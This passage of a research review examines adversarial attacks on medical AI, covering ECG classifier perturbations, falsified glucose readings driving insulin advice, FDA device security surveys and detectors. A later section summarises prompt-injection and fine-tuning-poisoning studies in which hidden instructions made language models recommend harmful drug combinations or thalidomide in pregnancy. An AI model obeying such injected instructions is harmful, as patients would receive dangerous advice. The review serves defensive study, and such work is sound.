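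A watermark added after capture, like a hash, would not reveal an earlier disturbance. *ConformalShift* (2026) attacks an ECG monitor by changing the order of events instead of the voltages.

### Defences tested in 2025

In *CPR*, Jia and Liao (2025) provide the most direct recent comparison of defences. They ran the smoothed attack on a network trained on PTB-XL, a large public collection of 12-lead ECGs.

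| Defence | F1 on unaltered ECGs | F1 under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.796 | 0.532 |
| Median filter | 0.796 | 0.541 |
| CardioDefense (removes noise) | 0.801 | 0.384 |
| Randomised smoothing | 0.802 | 0.632 |
| CPR | 0.793 | 0.632 |
| Adversarial training on the same attack | 0.795 | 0.712 |

A filter that removes jagged noise barely helps, since the attack contains none. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of each ECG and combines the answers. CPR, the pair's own method, separates the shape of the heartbeat from the background, with the aim of basing the diagnosis on the heartbeat alone.

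Adversarial training did best and had almost no effect on ordinary performance. Jia and Liao reject it because it requires too much computation, but they report no training times, and the extra computation would happen during training, not each time a patient has an ECG. However, the test favored adversarial training because the network had trained on the same kind of attack.

The paper also states that CPR matches the "certified robustness" of randomised smoothing. The two have the same F1 score under one attack, but that does not show that their certified robustness is equal. Randomised smoothing can come with a proof that no change below a certain size will alter a particular prediction. The proof for CPR covers only changes outside the heartbeats, and an attacker can alter the heartbeats too. The paper does not state the size limit used for the scores in the table, so they are hard to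 compare with the 2020 results.

The same pair's other paper, *SCAR*, shows how much the attack used in training matters. SCAR is a single smooth change that an attacker can add to anyone's ECG. It can reach 200 microvolts in some leads, 20 times the limit in the 2020 study. It misled the network it was built on 82% of the time, two other types of network 58% and 31%, and networks for two other datasets 29% and 35%.

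About 90% of the successful attacks produced a diagnosis of heart attack. The change raises the part of the tracing just after the main spike, a sign doctors use to recognise many heart attacks. A cardiologist might well make the same diagnosis from the altered ECG, so the attack is closer to forging a record than to exploiting a flaw in the network.

A network trained on ordinary PGD attacks scored 90.2% against SCAR, but one trained on SCAR scored only 2.98% against PGD, no better than the 4.1% of an undefended network. Han and colleagues' doubt about unfamiliar attacks was therefore justified only for the network trained on SCAR. A network trained on both kinds of attack also scored 90.2% against SCAR, but only 71.2% on unaltered ECGs.

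Adversarial training can also have benefits unrelated to security. In a 2024 conference abstract, *Transferability and Adversarial Training in Automatic Classification of the Electrocardiogram*, researchers trained networks on PTB-XL to detect atrial fibrillation, then adapted them to a second dataset. Adversarially trained networks reached an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.732, compared with 0.685 for ordinary ones, and needed about a quarter of the new data to reach similar performance.

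Research on brain signals has developed similarly. *SAFE* (2026) describes how small, deliberate changes to electrical recordings from the scalp made brain-computer interfaces misread them. A later defence aligns the recordings before adversarial training, and it improved accuracy on both altered and unaltered signals.

### Larger pretrained models

Developers increasingly take a model already trained on a huge collection of ECGs and adapt it to their own task. *FOUND-AF* (2026) compares nine such public models, which have between 0.4 million and 297 million adjustable weights. One family of models was trained on about 9.1 million ECGs.

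There is no good evidence yet that these models resist attacks better than smaller ones, and most comparisons don't measure this. *Looking Beyond Accuracy* (2026) notes that earlier benchmarks focus on how well the models perform their tasks, and it adds an analysis of the patterns the models learn internally.

Some pretrained models cope well with poor recordings. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2025) trained *TolerantECG* on noisy ECGs and on ECGs with missing leads, and it ranked first or second under various signal conditions on PTB-XL. But tolerance of accidental noise is weak evidence that a model can withstand deliberately chosen changes, as the experiments on handwritten digits described earlier showed.

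Indirect evidence from other pretrained models is discouraging. *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* (2025) tested general models that forecast how a series of measurements will continue. Small, deliberate changes to the input severely degraded their forecasts or pushed them towards values the attacker wanted. ECG classifiers do a different task, so they might behave differently. A fair test would adapt a pretrained model and train a small one from scratch on the same recordings, then run the same smoothed attack on both with the same limit.

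Publishing a model's weights also helps attackers, who can use them to try transfer attacks on commercial products adapted from that model.

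## False glucose readings and insulin advice

People with diabetes can check their glucose readings on a phone, so an attacker cannot hide a change as Han and colleagues did among the thousands of voltages in a heart tracing. But a false reading only has to be believable, and glucose varies widely within a day. In *Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems*, Elnawawy, Hallajiyan and colleagues (2024) used false high readings to make a model predict high glucose for patients whose glucose was normal or low. If an app recommended insulin based on such a prediction, the dose could be fatal.

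### From the sensor to the dose

Insulin lowers blood glucose. People with type 1 diabetes make little or none of it, so they inject it or wear a pump. Too little insulin leaves glucose high, which damages the body over time, while too much can make a person unconscious within hours.

The group counts glucose below about 70 to 80 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) as low, and levels from there to 125 as normal. It counts glucose as high if it is above 125 in a person who has not eaten recently, or above 180 two hours after a meal.

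In the system studied, a sensor worn on the body measures glucose about every five minutes and sends each reading to a phone app by short-range radio. The app combines the readings with records of meals, insulin doses and finger-prick tests, and sends this data to a model on a remote server, which forecasts the patient's glucose 30 or 60 minutes ahead. The app then recommends an insulin dose, which the patient injects or a pump delivers.

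Suppose one unit of insulin lowers a patient's glucose by 50 mg/dL and the target is 100. If the forecast is 250, the app might recommend three units, enough to lower glucose by 150. If the patient's glucose was really going to be 100, that dose would be enough to remove more glucose than the blood contains, and the patient would be in danger long before glucose reached zero.

The group based the system on DreaMed Advisor Pro, an FDA-authorised app. The company has not published the app's algorithm, so they substituted a published forecasting model, a bidirectional LSTM, which reads the recent history forwards and backwards. The data came from six people with type 1 diabetes in the public OhioT1DM dataset. Each person had about eight weeks of records, with roughly 10,000 readings for training and 2,500 for testing. The group attacked seven models, one for each patient and one trained on all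 six.

Before the attack, the models' root mean square error, an average that gives extra weight to large misses, was about 18 mg/dL. For forecasts an hour ahead, the published model's error was about 32 mg/dL.

### What the attacker could do

The simulated attacker could alter only the sensor's readings, by exploiting a weakness in its wireless link to the phone. The attacker could see but not change the patient's meals, insulin doses and finger-prick results, and did not know the model's internals or training data.

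The group generated the false readings with URET, a general-purpose program that tries sequences of permitted changes and keeps the most damaging ones. URET ranks the sequences by the model's loss, so the attacker has to know how the model responds to each one. This still counts as a black-box attack, but it assumes that an outsider can run many trial forecasts for a particular patient. The group did not test whether false readings prepared on a different model would work as well.

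Each altered reading had to be between 125 and 499 mg/dL in the fasting attack and between 180 and 499 in the after-meal attack. The upper limit was the highest value in the dataset. The group does not report how many readings in a row the attack changed, or by how much on average.

### Results for the six patients

The table gives the share of normal or low glucose instances in which the attack caused a forecast of high glucose, for the patients with the lowest and highest rates.

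| True state | Attack | Lowest success rate | Highest success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Fasting | 67.4% (patient 2) | 100% (patient 5) |
| Normal | After a meal | 44.2% (patient 2) | 97.9% (patient 5) |
| Low | Fasting | 72.4% (patient 3) | 100% (patient 5) |
| Low | After a meal | 28.0% (patient 3) | 100% (patient 5) |

The forecasting error rose in both attacks, and rose more in the after-meal one because the false readings were further from the truth.

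The fasting attack succeeded more often, which Elnawawy and colleagues attribute to the smaller changes it needed. But the fasting attacker could also use every value available to the after-meal attacker, and only had to push the forecast above 125 instead of 180, which makes success easier regardless of the size of the change.

They suggest that some patients were harder to attack because their richer histories produced better models. All six patients supplied about the same number of readings, so "richer" would have to mean more varied, and the group did not test this. Another possibility is that some patients' glucose was usually close to the threshold. With an ordinary error of 18 mg/dL, a model will sometimes forecast more than 125 for a patient who is at 120, even without an attack. The group does not report how often this happened, so the success rates may include some forecasts that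 were already high.

The group also stopped at the forecast and did not calculate insulin doses or simulate their effect on a patient, so the fatal overdose they warn of is an inference, though a reasonable one. The harm would also depend on any dose limits in the app and on whether the patient noticed something was wrong.

### False data or a fragile model?

Many of the changes Elnawawy and colleagues made to glucose readings cannot have been small, although they describe the changes in this kind of attack as "slight". For a reading of 100 mg/dL, the smallest permitted change was 25 mg/dL in the fasting attack and 80 in the after-meal attack, and the largest was 399. For a reading of 60, the smallest changes were 65 and 120. Changes could be small only when the reading was near the threshold, as in a change from 120 to 125.

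A good model should usually forecast high glucose when recent readings are high. *The Driver-Blindness Phenomenon* (2025) describes how deep forecasting models tend to rely on recent glucose trends and make too little use of insulin and meals. If such a model receives a false reading of 250 and forecasts 240, it is working normally and the error is in the data.

A simple ratio can separate the two problems:

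amplification = change in the forecast / largest change in any reading

Suppose an attacker raises the readings from 100 to 250 and the forecast rises from 105 to 245. The amplification is 140 / 150, or about 0.9, so the model has passed the error on without magnifying it. If raising the readings by 10 moved the forecast from 105 to 185, the amplification would be 8. That model would be fragile in the same way as the image classifiers and ECG networks, because a change too small to matter medically would reverse its output.

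The published success rates mix these two cases, and some of the results look more like the first. On average, the attack worked about as well starting from low glucose as from normal glucose, which the group takes as a sign of its strength. But a model that receives only the false reading has little information about how low the true one was, so the starting level should make little difference.

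The failures are harder to explain, because an attacker who could report 400 mg/dL for as long as necessary should be able to produce a high forecast for almost anyone. The 28% success rate for patient 3 therefore probably means that the attack changed too few readings or searched poorly, and it is weak evidence that this patient's model was resistant.

One useful further test would replace the readings with arbitrary high values instead of searching for effective ones. If that worked equally well, the search would have added nothing. Another would limit the changes to about the size of the sensor's own errors. In *ROAST*, Elnawawy and colleagues limited the changes to glucose readings in some attacks to 20 mg/dL. They report how often detectors caught those attacks but don't report how far the forecasts moved.

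The best evidence that false data alone can lead to wrong insulin advice comes from a system with no learned model. Bird, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Diabetes Technologies*, put a commercial glucose sensor in a stream of liquid and varied the liquid's glucose to match that of a simulated patient. The sensor's readings went to OpenAPS, an open-source program that calculates insulin doses from fixed equations. When the group made the sensor report falsely high values, the average gap between its readings and the simulated patient's true glucose rose from 3.6% to 18.8%, and the program recommended more insulin.

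The attack sometimes lapsed, so the readings jumped back to their true values and then up again. Sensors typically shut down when readings change too abruptly, but this one kept working. The experiment used one simulated adult and one meal, repeated three times, so it shows that the dose can rise but not how often patients would be harmed.

Fixed equations are also closer to what patients were using. *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the automated insulin systems then on the market did not use machine learning. False readings can also occur without an attack. Bird and colleagues cite a recall of sensors that had wrongly shown low glucose, with 736 severe adverse events and seven deaths reported.

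The two problems need different defences. Adversarial training can make a model less sensitive to small changes, but it cannot make the model reject a false reading of 300 without also making it reject a real one. Protecting the wireless link would stop this attack whichever model the app used. Comparing the sensor's reading with a finger-prick test might also stop it, because the simulated attacker could not alter that test.

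*GlucOS* (2024), a design for a secure insulin-delivery system, assumes that the learned model may be malicious and may command any dose, but leaves tampered sensors out of its threat model. It does consider an attacker who influences a patient's glucose readings through the carbohydrates in their food. Securing the sensor would not help against this attack because the readings are authentic.

### The survey of 20 authorised devices

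To find out whether other medical products had similar weak points, Elnawawy and colleagues examined 20 of the 521 machine-learning devices that the FDA had authorised by late 2022. They chose products from 13 medical fields, for use in hospitals and at home. For each one, they looked up the algorithm, published attacks on that type of algorithm, known weaknesses in compatible equipment, and any security information in the manufacturer's public summary.

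Thirteen of the 20 devices relied on equipment from other manufacturers. Nine of those 13 could be used with a sensor, camera or scanner that had a known weakness, and the group found no known weakness in the equipment for the other four. Attackers had to be nearby to exploit some of the weaknesses but could exploit others over the internet.

None of the nine was a diabetes product. Three of the 20 devices were for managing diabetes, and the group pointed to those devices' wireless links and online services. DreaMed Advisor Pro, the app behind the glucose experiment, was not among the 20.

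In the public documents for 11 devices, the group found no guideline for assessing security risks. Even manufacturers that addressed security rarely considered the connected equipment. For example, the developers of a later version of IDx-DR, the diabetic eye disease program that the FDA approved in 2018, assessed several security risks in the software but not in the camera that supplied its images. The camera came with a computer running an outdated operating system.

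The group also looked at authorised devices more broadly and found that over 80% of manufacturers either gave no information about a security assessment or used a method the group considered inadequate. By April 2025 Mitra and colleagues, from the same group, put the figure at over 65%. These percentages are a better measure of disclosure than of security, because a short public summary may leave out work that a manufacturer did. The FDA's requirements have also changed since many of these devices came out.

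The survey is less reliable about the algorithms. The group marked six of the 20 as guesses, which it made by looking for published algorithms that did the same task with similar data. A comparison with the later paper by Mitra and colleagues shows that others are doubtful too.

| Diabetes product | Algorithm in the 2024 survey | Algorithm in the 2025 paper |
|---|---|---|
| d-Nav | Multilayer network and LSTM | Reinforcement learning |
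| WellDoc BlueStar | Darknet-53, a convolutional network | Gradient-boosted decision trees (guess) |
| One Drop | Multilayer network | LSTM (guess) |

None of the 2024 entries in this table was marked as a guess. The 2025 paper also lists reinforcement learning as the best guess for DreaMed Advisor Pro. If that is correct, the app is quite different from the LSTM used in its place in the attack.

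Some of the published attacks are also a poor match for the products they are listed against. BlueStar processes numbers, but the attack listed for it was on a model that recognises eye disease in photographs. The group says that finding a published attack does not prove a device vulnerable, and they did not attack any of the 20 products. The survey's finding about connected equipment is stronger, because a weakness there could let in false data regardless of which algorithm the device uses.

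The group has since tried to automate this kind of search. In *SAMD*, Hallajiyan, Ge and colleagues (2026) used language models to look for known weaknesses in the equipment connected to five authorised devices, but over a third of the weaknesses their tool retrieved were irrelevant.

### Training detectors on patients who are harder to attack

The group used the differences between patients to design a defence. In *Learning from the Good Ones*, Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues (2025) trained programs to detect false readings using data from only the patients whose forecasts were hardest to manipulate. They expanded the dataset to 12 patients by adding the other six in OhioT1DM.

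They first attacked every patient and gave each moment a risk score:

R = S × (forecast without attack − forecast under attack)²

The severity coefficient S is 64 if the attack changes a low forecast to a high one, 32 if it changes a normal forecast to a high one, and 2 for the change considered least dangerous. Moving a forecast from 90 to 210 scores 32 × 120², or 460,800. Moving one from 60 to 210 scores 64 × 150², or 1,440,000, about three times as much.

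The researchers then sorted patients by how their scores changed over time, which produced a less vulnerable group of three and a more vulnerable group of nine. They had no specialists to set the severity coefficients, and they acknowledge that different values might change the groups. Patient 3 from the 2024 study was in the more vulnerable group, despite having been the hardest to attack when glucose was low.

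The less vulnerable patients tended to spend more time at normal glucose levels, so a false high reading stood out more in their records.

The group tested three detectors. A nearest-neighbour detector compares each reading with the most similar training examples, and a one-class support vector machine (SVM) draws a boundary around normal data. MAD-GAN uses a pair of neural networks to learn how several measurements change together over time. The table shows the effect of training the detectors on data from the three less vulnerable patients instead of all 12. Recall and precision here measure how well the detectors find false readings, not sick patients.

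| Detector | Change in recall | Change in precision |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | +27.5% | −5% |
| One-class SVM | +16.8% | +7.5% |
| MAD-GAN | None (already 100%) | Little or none |

These are relative changes, so a 27.5% gain would take a detector from catching 60 false readings in 100 to catching about 77. Using data from three patients chosen at random gave a smaller benefit, so using less data does not fully explain the improvement.

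MAD-GAN caught every false reading even when trained on all 12 patients, so the only benefit of selecting patients was a 75% reduction in training data. The simplest conclusion is that a hospital or app developer should use the better detector. MAD-GAN's success also suggests that the false readings were easy to recognise in context, probably because many were large jumps.

*ROAST*, the group's later version of this method, raised average recall for the more vulnerable patients from 0.65 to 0.71, although the detectors had not trained on those patients. But the drawbacks were sometimes larger than in the 2025 study. Under one-step attacks, the nearest-neighbour detector's precision fell from 0.60 to 0.39, so about six in ten of its alarms were false. Against the stronger PGD attack, Elnawawy and colleagues report an average recall of 0.62, slightly below the 0.65 of detectors trained on altered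 readings from all patients.

The alarm thresholds would also need to change before anyone could use these detectors. For several of them, the group set the threshold at the median score in the training data, so a detector trained only on ordinary readings would flag about half of those readings. A sensor that reports every five minutes produces 288 readings a day, so the patient could receive about 144 false alarms a day.

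Elnawawy and colleagues argue that missed attacks are worse than false alarms, because a missed attack can be fatal. But a false alarm may make the app withhold a genuine reading of 300 mg/dL when the patient needs insulin. Patients with poorly controlled diabetes would probably face this most often, since training data from patients with steadier glucose contains fewer genuine high readings.

### Telling an attack from a meal

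Another way to check a reading is to predict it from the patient's physiology. Emre Tosun, Teixeira and colleagues (2022), in *Detection of Bias Injection Attacks on the Glucose Sensor*, proposed doing this with a Kalman filter, which repeatedly predicts the next measurement and corrects itself when the measurement arrives. A chi-squared test then judges whether the difference is too large to be chance. For a single reading, the test compares

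(reading − prediction)² / variance of the usual prediction error

with a threshold. Suppose the filter predicts 120 mg/dL and its errors have a standard deviation of 10. A reading of 145 gives 25² / 100, or 6.25. This exceeds 3.84, the threshold that ordinary errors pass 5% of the time, so the test raises an alarm.

A meal the patient forgot to enter could produce the same reading, and meals are the main difficulty that Emre Tosun and colleagues address. Even without meals, a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about 14 false alarms a day from 288 readings. Raising the threshold to 10.8 would reduce false alarms to about one every three or four days, but an attacker could then shift a reading by up to 33 mg/dL without setting off the alarm.

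### Watching the insulin doses

A system can also check the dose itself, which would help whether the fault is in the sensor, the model or the pump. *PIPAC* (2013) used pump logs to learn how much insulin a patient normally takes, how fast and at what times of day. It then set a safe range that changed with the patient's habits. On logs from several patients, covering up to six months, it detected as many as 98% of single overdoses.

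*Personalized insulin dose manipulation attack and its detection using interval-based temporal patterns* (Levy-Loboda, Sheetrit and colleagues, 2022) uses data from more patients and also covers doses that are too small. The data are 225,780 log entries from the pumps and glucose sensors of 47 people with type 1 diabetes, 34 of them children, at two clinics in Israel.

The researchers could not give real patients dangerous doses, so they simulated the attacks. They built a model that predicted with nearly 90% accuracy how each patient's glucose would respond to a changed dose, and used it to create records of attacks. Their detectors then searched for patterns in how events overlapped or followed one another, such as a rise in insulin followed by a fall in glucose.

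Overdoses were easier to detect than underdoses, with an area under the curve more than 25% higher. Attacks on children were harder to detect than attacks on adults. Separate models for adults and children worked best for overdoses, and a single model for everyone worked best for underdoses, so training a detector for each patient was not the best choice for either.

The ordinary records contained real glucose readings, while the attack records contained simulated responses. The detectors may therefore have learned partly to recognise the simulation, so the results may overstate how well they would detect a real attack.

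Checking the dose can also miss an attack that falsifies sensor readings. If an attacker raises a patient's readings just before dinner, the extra insulin may look like an ordinary dose for a large meal. *PIPAC* would be more likely to flag the same dose in the middle of the night, when the patient does not usually take one.

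## Edited clinical text read by language models

A program can check whether the single number a glucose model produces is too high. Errors are harder to detect when a language model reads a clinical note and writes a summary, a list of possible diagnoses or several paragraphs of advice, because one dangerous sentence can appear among twenty correct ones. The edits in these experiments also tend to be larger than the faint noise added to images or heart tracings. Most of the experiments measure how a model responds to false information or hidden instructions, and few test whether harmless rewording changes its answer.

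### Answers without a decision boundary

A language model generates its answer one word or word fragment at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next word or fragment and usually picks one partly at random. Each choice affects the later ones, so changing a word in the clinical note can alter the answer at any point or not at all.

An attack on a mortality model succeeds when it changes the prediction from "survives" to "dies". When a model answers in free text, researchers have to define success themselves. One group may count every answer that discusses an invented disease as a failure, while another counts only answers that recommend a dangerous drug, so the same answers can give very different attack success rates. Researchers often use a second language model to count the failures, and it makes mistakes too.

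Because of this randomness, some answers would change without any attack. If a model recommends an MRI scan for 30 of 100 patients on one run and 34 on the next, a rise to 35 under attack is very little evidence that the attack had an effect.

An attacker cannot make a tiny numerical change to a word or a diagnosis code, so an edit's effect on meaning matters more than its size. Rewording, such as a misspelling or an abbreviation, does not change the medical facts, so a good model should give the same advice. The hypothetical opioid note in the *Science* article was meant as an example of rewording. A false detail changes the facts, so even a good model may reasonably change its advice. An injected instruction is text that the model treats as a command about what to write.

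### Misspellings and other noise in 15 languages

Of these experiments, the one in *CLINIC* comes closest to testing a small perturbation. *CLINIC* is a set of 28,800 test items on health topics in 15 languages. Ghosh, Sridhar and colleagues (2025) based it mainly on MedlinePlus, a US government health website with professional translations. They tested 13 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and three models trained for medicine.

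In one task, the researchers misspelled medical terms, mixed languages and scripts, added irrelevant medical text, used confusing abbreviations, or did all four at once. They then scored how similar each model's answers to the edited and original questions were. A higher score means the answer changed less. The table gives the scores for a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, one of the two models they found most robust.

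| Change to the question | English | Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelled medical terms | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Mixed languages and scripts | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Irrelevant medical text | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Confusing abbreviations | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| All four together | 0.79 | 0.47 |

The last English score is odd. Irrelevant text alone changed the answers more than the combined edit that includes it, yet adding more noise should not bring the answers closer to the originals. The combined edits may have been milder in English than in other languages.

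The scores are also hard to interpret because Ghosh and colleagues do not report how much two answers to the same unaltered question differ. Another task offers a rough guide: they added a risk factor to a case and then ruled it out in the question, which should have left the advice unchanged, and the same model's English answers scored 0.88. A misspelling therefore changed the answers only a little more than adding a risk factor and then ruling it out.

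Similarity is a poor measure of correctness. "Give the drug" and "do not give the drug" share most of their words and may score as very similar, while two correct answers with different wording may score lower. *CLINIC* shows that noise changes what models write, but it does not show how often noise makes their advice wrong.

The group did not search for the misspelling or abbreviation that would do the most damage to a particular model, so the test is more like adding random noise to an image than like running PGD.

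### One invented detail in a case

In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) gave six language models 300 fictional patient cases that physicians had checked. Each case contained one invented laboratory test, physical or radiological sign, or medical condition. They ran each model on every case three times, once with its normal settings, once with a prompt designed to reduce errors, and once with its randomness set to zero, which produced 5,400 answers. They counted an answer as a failure if it elaborated on the invented detail.

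The helpful prompt was a one-line reminder that the information provided might be inaccurate, according to *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation*, a press release from Mount Sinai, the New York institution that led the work.

Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) then ran a similar test on GPT-5 in *New Model, Old Risks?*

| Failure rate | Without the caution | With the caution |
|---|---|---|
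| Average of the six models | 66% | 44% |
| GPT-4o, the best of the six | 53% | 23% |
| GPT-5 | 65% | 7.67% |

The caution cut errors by a third on average and by more than half for GPT-4o, though one of the senior researchers describes it in the press release as cutting them nearly in half. Reducing the randomness of the models' output made no significant difference, so accepting the invented detail was usually the models' most probable answer, not just an unlucky pick.

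GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4o without the caution and much better with it. The size of the improvement suggests that GPT-5 could often detect a problem with the detail but did not flag it unprompted. The caution may instead have made it reject anything unfamiliar, in which case it might also reject real but rare diseases. Adding real rare findings to some cases would distinguish between these explanations.

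Adding one detail changes few words, but it puts a false statement about the patient into the text. The researchers did not tailor the detail to any model's weaknesses, and the models erred by treating it as true. In this respect, the experiment is more like the false glucose readings than the noise on the mole photograph.

A doctor who reads an unfamiliar test name in a colleague's note may also assume that the test exists, and it would be useful to know how often doctors accept the same 300 false details. But a doctor is unlikely to explain how to treat a disease they have never heard of. Mahmud Omar, the lead researcher, reports that the chatbots often confidently explained conditions that do not exist. Accepting a false detail is partly excusable, but inventing more information about it is not, and the failure rate combines the two.

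Allaf and Ozcan (2026) gave five models 100 questions about orthodontics, 45 of which named something that does not exist. In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, they argue that a plain count of hallucinations gives the same weight to an invented citation and an invented treatment protocol, although a clinician would act on them very differently.

### Easier and harder versions of the test

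Models do better when they only have to pick an answer from a list. *CLINIC* includes a test with deliberately nonsensical medical questions. In English, Gemini 2.5 Pro handled 93.1% of them correctly, GPT-4o-mini 73.5% and the small model Phi-4-mini 43.9%. The options probably help by giving a clue that the question is faulty. Scores also varied by language, with Gemini 1.5 Flash scoring 91.8% in English and 78.7% in Somali.

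Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a harder test, *MHB*, with 4,695 cases checked by 60 physicians. Some cases pair a genuine patient report with a question that assumes something false, such as a request to calculate a tumour index that does not exist. In others, the researchers rewrote an earlier part of a conversation. For example, a user reports severe chest pain and sweating, the assistant's altered reply blames stress, and the user asks how best to rest. The model then has to contradict what appears to be its own advice and send the user to emergency care.

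The best model, Claude 4 Sonnet, had a failure rate of 29.1%, and the worst had 59.0%. These rates are lower than those of Omar and colleagues, but the two groups counted failures differently. Lu and colleagues gave each case about four criteria and measured the share of them that an answer failed. An answer that accepted the false index but met two other criteria would have a failure rate of 33%, whereas Omar and colleagues would have counted it as a complete failure.

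### False advice in real discharge notes

For a study published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026, Omar and other colleagues later took real hospital discharge summaries from the MIMIC database and inserted one false recommendation into each (HLTH, *Mount Sinai Study*, 2026). In one example, the false advice for a patient bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus was to drink cold milk. They also used 300 simulated cases and health discussions from social media.

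Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* puts the study at nine models and more than a million prompts, while HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren't immune to medical misinformation* puts it at 20 models and 3.4 million prompts. The prompts presented each claim once neutrally and ten times with a named logical fallacy, such as circular reasoning.

The models accepted false claims more often from discharge notes than from social media, according to Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026). Larger models tended to be harder to mislead, but *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* notes exceptions.

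Clinicians sensibly give a hospital note more weight than a forum post, but the models sometimes did so even when the advice contradicted ordinary medical knowledge. A gastroenterologist would probably reject the advice to drink cold milk, whoever had signed the note. The comparison between sources is also slightly unfair, because the notes and posts contained different false claims, and those in the notes may have been more believable. Putting the same claim in both would show how much the source matters.

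A model could check such advice against a clinical guideline, provided nobody had tampered with the guideline. *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools* describes a test of this weakness with 500 simulated cases. In each case, the model receives an authentic guideline excerpt and an altered one, and has to choose the more trustworthy.

### Hidden instructions and obedient models

In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) changed the instructions that came with the patient's note, but not the note itself. They imagined a medical chatbot whose supplier adds instructions to every request that the user can't see. A malicious supplier could use these instructions to tell the model what to recommend.

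The group had GPT-4 shorten discharge notes from MIMIC-III to about a sixth of their length and tested the attack on 200 of them. The table shows how often two of the models made each recommendation.

| Recommendation | GPT-4o, normal | GPT-4o, attacked | Llama 3.3 70B, normal | Llama 3.3 70B, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 vaccine | 88.1% | 6.5% | 99.5% | 2.5% |
| Harmful drug combination | 1.0% | 61.2% | 3.0% | 86.0% |
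| CT scan | 64.2% | 90.0% | 79.5% | 98.0% |
| MRI scan | 29.9% | 93.5% | 36.0% | 95.5% |

These changes are very large, but they mainly measure how well the models follow instructions. The hidden text was a direct instruction, and models are trained to follow instructions from whoever sets them up. PMC-Llama 13B, an older model trained on medical text, recommended the harmful combination for only 11.4% of notes under attack. Yang and colleagues found that it often failed to understand the instructions, so its apparent resistance came from being a worse model. A perturbation budget isn't useful here, since the attacker can add as much text as the prompt allows.

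The vaccine results also need careful interpretation because the models disagreed widely before the attack. GPT-4 recommended the vaccine for every patient, while Llama 2 70B recommended it for only 8%. The group's success rate counts only recommendations that the attack reversed, so for Llama 2 70B it is based on about 16 notes.

Yang and colleagues conclude that newer models are no safer, and Llama 3.3 was easier to manipulate than the Llama 2 models. The GPT results are more mixed. Under attack, GPT-4o recommended the harmful drug combination less often than the older GPT-4 (61.2% versus 80.6%) but recommended MRI scans slightly more often.

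### Rewording as a defence

The group then had GPT-4o reword each prompt before the target model received it. This lowered the attack's success rate by an average of 33.4% for GPT-4o but only 5.7% for Llama 3.3 (both probably percentage points). The rewording may sometimes have dropped or softened the hidden instruction. The group also suggests comparing a model's answer to the original prompt with its answer to the reworded one, since a large difference could reveal tampering.

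Yang and colleagues report that GPT-4's accuracy at telling clean answers from malicious ones was below 1%. If the test contained equal numbers of both, labelling every answer clean would have scored 50%, so the figure probably means GPT-4 recognised fewer than 1% of the malicious ones. The malicious answers came with plausible medical reasons, which makes them hard for human readers to spot too.

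In a separate poisoning experiment, the group trained models on manipulated answers instead of hiding an instruction in the prompt. GPT-4o then recommended the vaccine for 20.4% of patients, compared with 99.5% after training on clean answers. Its score on a standard medical exam fell only from 81.9% to 78.9%, so a hospital that checked only exam scores might not notice. But because this attack has no trigger, the model gives bad advice to ordinary patients too, and a hospital that tested it on a few dozen vaccine questions would see the problem. The attack also needed far more poisoned data than the missing-value backdoor. For some recommendations, its effect was still growing when three-quarters of the training examples were malicious.

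### Changing the patient's message on the way

In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots that advise patients directly. They simulated an attacker who adds hidden text to a patient's message before it reaches the model. In the milder scenarios, the text steered the model towards an unsuitable product. In the most dangerous ones, it included fabricated research or guidelines. These latter attacks therefore combined an instruction with false information, and the results don't show which had more effect.

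The main experiment tested three small commercial models on 12 medical scenarios, with three attacked and three ordinary conversations for each model in each scenario. The models made an unsafe recommendation in 102 of 108 attacked conversations (94.4%), compared with 4 of 108 ordinary ones. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite did so in every attacked conversation. Claude 3 Haiku did so in 30 of 36, but always refused to recommend thalidomide, a drug that causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant patient. After the patient asked about safety, the models still made the unsafe recommendation in 75 of the 108 attacked conversations.

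In October 2025 the group tried a refined version of the thalidomide scenario on larger models. The attack succeeded in all five attempts on GPT-5, all five on Gemini 2.5 Pro and four of five on Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and none of the models recommended the drug without it. These results show that the attack can work on such models, but one scenario and five attempts per model are far too few to rank them. These three are the newest models named in any of these experiments, and their developers have since released newer ones.

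Lee and colleagues argue that hospitals should concentrate on preventing prompt injection, because the resulting advice can look like normal medical reasoning. This is true of an unnecessary scan or a doubtful supplement, but less so of thalidomide in pregnancy, which an ordinary prescribing program can block with a fixed rule, whatever caused the recommendation.

The attacker in this experiment, who can rewrite a patient's message on the patient's own device, could probably rewrite the reply as well and would not need to mislead the model. The same goes for Yang and colleagues' malicious supplier, who controls what the user sees.

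An instruction hidden in a health record would be a different kind of attack, because its writer might control only one of the hundreds of documents the model reads. Neither group tested this. A suitable experiment would put the instruction in one note, leave the rest of the record and the system prompt unchanged, and compare how often the instruction changed the model's advice with how often an ordinary false statement in the same place did.

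## Recorded incidents and the rules for medical devices

Nearly all the attacks described so far took place in simulations or on test equipment. Evidence of attacks on models that help treat real patients is much harder to find. In 2019, Finlayson and colleagues knew of no such attacks. Mitra and colleagues searched US device records up to 2024 and did not attribute any event to one, but their search could easily have missed an attack and does not cover the past two years.

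### What the incident records contain

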